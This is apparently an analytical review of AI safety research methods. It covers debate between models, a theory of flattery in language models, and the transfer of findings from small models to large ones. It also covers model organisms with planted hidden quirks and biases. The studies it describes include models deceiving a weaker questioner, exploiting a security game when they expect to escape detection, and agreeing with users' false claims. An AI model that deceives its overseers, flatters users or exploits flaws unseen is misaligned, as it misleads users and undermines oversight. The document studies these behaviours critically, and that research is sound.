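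Human judges make mistakes too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics. They chose claims so that about half the judges would start with the wrong belief. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who picked the true claim rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one side did not improve. Debate clearly helped, but the judges who read one still did not do much better than a coin toss, and fell far short of a judge who is always right.

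The effect of debate varied between AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help.

None of these debates broke claims into parts as the newer protocols require, so they provide evidence about judges and debate in general but little evidence about whether models can produce stable arguments.

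A low error rate in an experiment also cannot replace the guarantee in a theorem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has one model defend an answer while a weaker model questions it. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, it fooled the questioner 12 times. When they told it to be strategic, it succeeded 18 times (9.1 per cent). Their theory needs an upper limit on the success of *any* deceiver, and they point out that testing two deceivers cannot establish one. A cleverer deceiver might do much better. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for overrated text, because a failed search shows only that one search method failed.

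### A prediction about flattery

Nobody can yet determine a language model's assumptions about the world from its weights with much confidence. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives a prediction from an assumption about what models believe, and reports that the prediction held for six language models.

The theory concerns an agent whose user says something false. The agent can agree with the user or correct them, and each reply has some chance of earning a reward. The agent doesn't know these chances, and it wrongly treats agreement and honesty as opposites. If it thinks that agreeing earns a reward with probability θ, it assumes that correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ.

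Suppose agreeing with the user is actually rewarded 60 per cent of the time and correcting the user 90 per cent. An agent that always agrees sees rewards 60 per cent of the time, concludes that correcting would be rewarded only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects the user also keeps its policy. Now suppose the true figures are 30 and 40 per cent. The agent that agrees concludes that correcting must be rewarded 70 per cent of the time, and switches. It then sees rewards 40 per cent of the time, concludes that agreeing must be rewarded 60 per cent of the time, and switches back.

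So behaviour should change abruptly when either chance of reward crosses 50 per cent. Honesty is the only stable outcome when correcting is rewarded more than half the time *and* agreeing is rewarded less than half the time. For an agent that knew the true chances, correcting would only have to be rewarded more often than agreeing.

To test this, Xu and colleagues had models answer users who said things like "I think the earth is flat, right?" They told each model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check its history for what had earned one. They tried 100 combinations of the two chances, running each combination ten times for 50 exchanges. Each prompt included only the last ten exchanges. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Their weights stayed fixed during the experiment, so all the learning came from the history in the prompt.

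The results broadly matched the theory. Models nearly always corrected the user when only honesty was well rewarded, and nearly always agreed when only agreement was. Results varied a lot when both were well rewarded. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both were poorly rewarded.

### Would other explanations predict the same?

Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that already knows both probabilities. A model with ten noisy observations was unlikely to behave like that agent, so outperforming this baseline gives the theory little support.

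A fairer comparison is with a learner that forgets but has no mistaken beliefs about honesty. It estimates how often each of the two replies is rewarded, chooses the one with the higher estimate, and assumes 50 per cent for any reply missing from its last ten exchanges. If it agreed in all ten and was rewarded 60 per cent of the time, it keeps agreeing, because its estimate for the other reply is only 50 per cent. If it was rewarded 30 per cent of the time, it switches to the other reply, and it may switch back once the low rewards for agreeing have dropped out of its last ten exchanges.

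| Chance of reward for agreeing and for correcting | Agent that treats them as opposites | Forgetful learner | Agent that knows both chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 80% | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% and 20% | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| 60% and 90% | May stick with either | May stick with either | Corrects |
| 30% and 40% | Switches back and forth | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

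The forgetful learner makes the same predictions as the theory, including the change at 50 per cent, so the short memory that Xu and colleagues gave the models might be enough to explain the results. The experiment therefore cannot show that models confuse honesty with agreement.

An even simpler rule is to repeat a reply that was rewarded and switch after one that was not. This also produces frequent switching when both replies are rarely rewarded. But in the middle of the region where only honesty is often rewarded, a model following this rule would still agree about a quarter of the time. The models there hardly ever agreed, which counts against this explanation.

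It is also unclear how sudden the changes were. For most of the models, Xu and colleagues group the results into four regions divided at 50 per cent, and these regions would differ even if behaviour changed gradually.

A better test would give a model a longer, lopsided history, such as 90 exchanges in which it agreed with the user and was rewarded 54 times, and 10 in which it corrected the user and was rewarded 9 times. A learner that estimates the two reward rates separately would compare 60 per cent for agreeing with 90 per cent for correcting, and start correcting. An agent that treats the two actions as opposites has to fit a single number to all 100 exchanges. It would conclude that agreeing is rewarded 55 per cent of the time and correcting 45 per cent, and keep agreeing. The two explanations predict different behaviour in this test, so either result would be informative.

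The other experiment is easier to explain away. In a security game, a model could report a problem for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it escaped detection and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45 per cent. The theory implies that an agent unable to imagine a risk that high will keep exploiting, whatever happens to it. Models in the "overconfident" group kept exploiting even when they were almost certain to be caught. Models in the "pessimistic" group almost never exploited, even when there was no risk.

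But the prompt for the overconfident group told the models that they thought the risk was below 10 per cent and rarely changed their minds, "even after failures". The prompt for the pessimistic group told the models that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was their highest priority. Any model that follows instructions would produce these results. For a third group, whose beliefs could fall on either side of 45 per cent, the theory allows both exploiting and reporting, so almost any mixture of the two would have been consistent with it.

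Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape models' beliefs and not only choose what to reward. That may be good advice, but the security game shows only that instructions about beliefs change behaviour. Their theory of flattery is about beliefs that models acquire through training on human feedback. To test that theory, researchers would have to train copies of a model with different chances of reward for agreement and honesty, then give each copy a choice for which the theory and its rivals predict different behaviour.

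## Do findings from small or specially trained models carry over to larger ones?

Many researchers study small trained networks as a step between the theorem and the real agent. Unlike the agent in the corridor, a small network is learned, so it already has some of the untidiness that the proofs leave out. Researchers can also train it hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which would cost far too much with the language model that fixes the billing error. But they need a reason to think that the large network works the same way, just as biologists do when they apply results from animals to humans.

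### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose toxicologists want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people. Testing it on people would be unethical, so they feed it to rats, and the rats get tumours. This is evidence about people only if rats resemble people in whatever makes the chemical dangerous. To establish that, they would apparently have to know how the chemical acts in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. According to Reiss (2017), it arises when the model and the target differ in important ways and the target is harder to study.

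Assuming a small model and a larger one are alike until somebody finds a difference doesn't solve the problem. As Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, researchers who know little about either system will know of few differences, so this rule permits the most extrapolation where people know the least. The rule can also be dangerous. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients, whose livers processed it differently.

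Steel's proposed solution is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms* introduced. Researchers trace the mechanism stage by stage in the animal, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. Late stages are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes a later stage.

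Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on crops. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in adult mice. People who eat more of it get more liver cancer, though something else might be responsible. Researchers found that the livers of all three species convert the poison to a similar reactive form. Mice then neutralise this form very effectively, while rats and people don't, and what remains binds to DNA and causes mutations. Steel concluded that rats are the better guide to people. The researchers could study the human stages in cells in a dish, without exposing people to the poison.

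Howick and colleagues object that once someone has studied human cells, the rats are redundant. That seems too strong, because the human cells show only that the poison damages DNA, and the rats are needed to show that tumours follow. Their objection about missing mechanisms is more serious, because a treatment can act through a route nobody thought to compare. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting fewer sudden deaths. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5 per cent of those taking either of two of these drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2 per cent of those taking a placebo.

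The aflatoxin example has also become more complicated. *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* reports that rat liver cells performed one of the main neutralising reactions about as well as mouse cells did, but ended up with far more poison bound to their DNA. Comparing the DNA damage supports Steel's choice, but someone who compared only the neutralising reaction could have chosen the wrong animal.

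Neural network researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can record everything that happens inside a large network without harming anyone. But they can do this only once the network exists, and they often can't interpret the recordings.

### Copying a learning rate

The clearest success concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves a network's weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Engineers can try dozens of values on a small network but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. Copying the best value from a small network to a large one used to work badly. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the network's width, the number of units in each layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

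Greg Yang and Edward Hu found a remedy by studying what happens as width grows without limit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a program adds up n random numbers, each typically about 1 in size and as likely to be negative as positive, then multiplies the total by c. The total is typically about √n in size, so to keep the output about 1 in size, c must be about 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000. Using 0.1 for the larger sum would make the output ten times too large. If the engineer instead writes c as α/√n and tunes α, the best α is about 1 for both sums, so the value found on the smaller one can be reused on the larger.

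Yang and Hu's rule, the *maximal update parametrisation*, similarly rescales a network's settings so that an update changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Each unit in a hidden layer sums contributions from n other units. Updates tend to push those contributions in the same direction, so the change in the sum grows with n. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion. The embedding layer, which turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, doesn't need this reduction because it only looks up an entry in a table.

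*Tensor Programs V* reports tuning a model with 13 million weights and copying the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The resulting model beat the published scores for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Copying settings from a model with 40 million weights to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many, also beat the published results. That tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the main training run. Beating published scores is weak evidence that the copied settings were the best ones, since the original developers may have tuned their models badly. The paper gives better evidence by training networks of many widths and showing that the best learning rate hardly changed between them.

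The theory covered changes in width. For deeper networks and longer training, *Tensor Programs V* had only experimental evidence that settings carried over. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), however, trained networks of one width for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps and found that longer runs need lower peak learning rates. Its correction divides the rate by the cube root of the increase in length, so a run eight times as long would need half the rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the original method works mainly early in training, unless engineers also adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

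*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave a firmer basis for reusing a small network's best learning rate in a larger one, for deep linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. Even there, *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that knowing the best rate settles as width grows is not enough, because it might settle so slowly that a small network's best rate is still a poor guide.

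The method may work for reasons other than those given in its derivation. The derivation assumes that width is enormous compared with the number of training steps, that updates line up fully with the activity they act on, and that the amount of data stays fixed as networks grow. All three assumptions are false in practice, as Kalra and Barkeshli note in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026). They identified four differences between the new rule and the standard one and trained language models with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the new rule's benefit came from the embedding layer. The standard rule, as they define it, lowers every layer's learning rate as width grows, so a network 32 times as wide learns its embeddings at one thirty-second of the rate. Correcting that alone made the standard rule about as good as the new one.

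So the advice carried over even though the theory behind it was mostly irrelevant, at least for networks trained this way. An engineer who only wants a good learning rate can use the rule anyway, but someone who wants to extend it to a different kind of network needs to know which part of it matters.

### More features than dimensions

Another small model was meant to explain what large networks store. Researchers had noticed that a single unit in an image network might respond both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that this happens because of *superposition*, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

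The toy network in "Toy Models of Superposition" is trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the original list. Suppose there are five features and only two numbers. If the features are often on at the same time, the network keeps the two most important and discards the rest. If they are rarely on, it keeps all five by giving each a direction that points to a different corner of a regular pentagon.

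Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. Switching on one feature therefore gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero. This leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69, and slightly larger weights bring it back to 1.

This goes wrong when two features are on together. If their corners aren't adjacent, both read as zero, and the feature between them appears to be on when it is off. But if each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when one is on, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that any other is on too. The network therefore stores five features in the space of two and makes few mistakes.

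If large networks also use superposition, researchers might be able to undo it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. In 2024 Anthropic applied one with room for 34 million directions to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that direction, the model began describing itself as the bridge. The number of directions is weak evidence of superposition, because an autoencoder with room for millions will tend to find many. The amplification experiment is better evidence that at least some of the directions play the role their labels suggest.

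OpenAI used an autoencoder to find 16 million directions in GPT-4 the same year. But when its researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had therefore missed much of the information GPT-4 was using.

The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders in 2025 were mostly practical. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests using a model's internal activity. A simple classifier trained directly on that activity did better than one that used a sparse autoencoder's features, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one large case, only about 30 per cent of the features matched.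 If autoencoders were simply finding features that already existed in the model, different runs should agree on more of them.

Results with sparse autoencoders in 2026 were mixed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found so little usable signal from them that it left them out of its main results. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that sparse autoencoder features helped an AI auditor discover a racial bias hidden in a medical model.

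Much of this is probably because Elhage and colleagues made up the toy network's five features themselves, as independent quantities that are either present or absent. A language model's features need not be like that. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a list of separate directions describes badly. Nobody has the true list of features for Claude or GPT-4 to compare with an autoencoder's, either. Checking whether an autoencoder has found the features therefore runs into the extrapolator's circle, because it would require already knowing them.

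### Planting the answer

In AI research, a *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have some trait, such as a secret preference, so that they can study it under control. Because they know what they planted, they can rank tools for reading the model's internal activity by how well they find it, then use the best ones on ordinary models. This assumes that a planted trait looks like one that arose by itself.

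Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They planted each quirk by seven methods, making 61 models with about a billion weights each. Some methods trained the model to imitate example conversations or documents. Others trained it to prefer one answer from a pair (direct preference optimisation). The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the data that the model's original developers had used for this kind of training.

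The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool's success depended only on behaviour, it should have found the quirk about equally easily in each of these models. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led an investigator to the right quirk 41 per cent of the time on average, but only 11 per cent of the time for models made by the realistic method.

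They also made 96 models by training "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk or were instructed to show one. For students of the models that already had a quirk, the oracle's success rate was 16 per cent. This may be because the original training texts had an unnatural style that left traces the tools could detect, and the students were not trained on those texts.

Earlier work had suggested diluting the quirk with unrelated training data to make the test harder, but this did not work reliably. In eight comparisons, dilution made the quirk much harder for the oracle to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because shuffling the order of the training data hardly mattered, at least for the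 cake models.

Wang and colleagues cite this finding as showing that results depend "strongly and unpredictably" on the training recipe. They suspected that damage was part of the reason, since training a model hard on one narrow behaviour can make it worse at everything else. A damaged model is a poor stand-in for one people would use, so they compared each organism with the model it came from, checking its general knowledge, its conversation, and how natural its reasoning and internal activity looked.

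Wang and colleagues began with 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. On a scale where the original model scores 100, these models scored 86 for conversation and 47 for natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues then trained in the same rules again using preference pairs, which repaired much of the damage. They also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity directly into words. Its usefulness for recovering the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities improved most.

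The researchers then planted biases in a medical question-answering model with 8 billion weights. One group of models leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. For all three biases, training on preference pairs preserved more medical knowledge than training on examples did. Mixing in ordinary conversations, a common precaution, made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons.

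The most effective repair was to average each trained weight with its original value. One model with the age bias still showed it as often as before when the average was 80 per cent trained weight and 20 per cent original. Giving the original weights a larger share restored more of the model's medical accuracy, but past some point the bias began to fade.

Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor investigate 163 of these models. They conclude that their quality checks predict how much a tool will reveal about a bias. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more of the bias in their internal activity (a correlation of +0.49), but among models with the gender bias, those with better conversation revealed less (−0.40). These correlations are hard to use because an auditor examining an ordinary model doesn't know which bias it has, and so wouldn't know which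 way to adjust.

The two studies also point to different conclusions about whether realism makes a quirk harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues found that their more realistic training often hid a quirk better. When Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the same models, the logit lens revealed more in those that had kept more of their original abilities. Both results can be right, because "realistic" refers to how the quirk was introduced in Szablewski's study and to how little else changed in Wang's. But a developer still can't tell from them whether tests on model organisms are generally too easy or too hard. Testing a tool on more organisms would help only if they don't all share the same unnatural origin. The same problem arises with Levins's models when they share a false core.

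### Lessons about training

Findings about how to train models have carried over better than findings about how to examine their internals. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) deliberately took three lessons about supervised fine-tuning from one setting to another. Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on example answers.

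Anthropic reported that Claude behaved well in a wider range of situations when its training examples included the reasons for good behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested a small version of this on a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it on maths answers with the final result in a box, and it then boxed 10 per cent of its answers to questions unrelated to maths. When every training example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answers, it boxed 94.5 per cent.

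An irrelevant sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, also raised the figure, to 62.5 per cent. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Stating the reason clearly helps, but part of the improvement has some other cause, and nobody knows whether that cause also affected Claude.

The lesson about preserving abilities carried over from small models to a larger one. Other researchers had noticed that a model can lose skill when trained on text written by a different model. De la Fuente and Conmy reproduced this in models with 4 billion weights, then turned to Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion. To make Qwen3-32B less self-interested, an earlier project had trained it on answers that Claude wrote to reflect a philosophy of impermanence. The training worked, but nobody had reported what it did to the model's abilities.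 The table shows scores on a test of difficult science questions, and how often the model misbehaved in fictional scenarios about murder and smuggling out data.

| Training given to Qwen3-32B | Science questions correct | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions | 69% | 4% |
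| Claude's answers first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers from the start recovered nearly all the lost skill and kept the good behaviour. Using Claude's answers to the same ordinary questions didn't recover the skill, which is good evidence that which model wrote the text matters and that variety alone isn't enough. The loss may be narrower than it looks, because smaller models trained on another model's text didn't do clearly worse on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

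The last row of the table illustrates their remaining lesson, that harmless later training can erase a trait. They confirmed this on two finished models from the earlier project. One had trained only on Claude's answers, and ordinary further training erased up to 88 per cent of its improvement in behaviour. The other had trained first on documents explaining the philosophy, and it lost up to 39 per cent. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures could easily change if they repeated it.

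### What the successes have in common

In the cases that carried over, people could measure the result in the large network. An engineer who copies a learning rate finds out during training whether it works, and de la Fuente and Conmy could give the larger model the same science test as the smaller ones. The small network is still useful, even if the rats were redundant as Howick and colleagues thought, because searching for a good setting takes much more computation than checking one. An engineer can try a hundred settings on a small network and confirm the best one with a single large run.

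The supposed cause was also the same process in both networks. Large and small networks learn by the same kind of update, so a finding about updates has a good chance of applying to both. It tends to fail where something else changes with size, such as the length of training. Engineers found that problem by comparing networks at the point where theory and practice differed, much as Steel recommends.

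Model organisms are likely to differ from their targets in how they acquired the trait. Researchers plant a quirk by training the model briefly on a narrow set of texts, whereas a dangerous trait in a real agent would probably develop over months of varied training that nobody designed to produce it. Szablewski and colleagues showed that changing how the trait is trained in can change the result a great deal, even when the behaviour stays the same. Model organisms can still show that a tool fails, since a tool that misses a planted quirk has at least one blind spot, but they are much weaker evidence that a tool will succeed on an ordinary model.

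Researchers could narrow this gap by testing their tools on faults that developers discovered by accident in large models, and checking whether the tools that do best on model organisms also do best there. But this would only test the tools on faults that somebody had noticed. Tools for reading a model's internal activity are most useful for faults that nobody has noticed, and researchers have no known answers to check the tools against in those cases.
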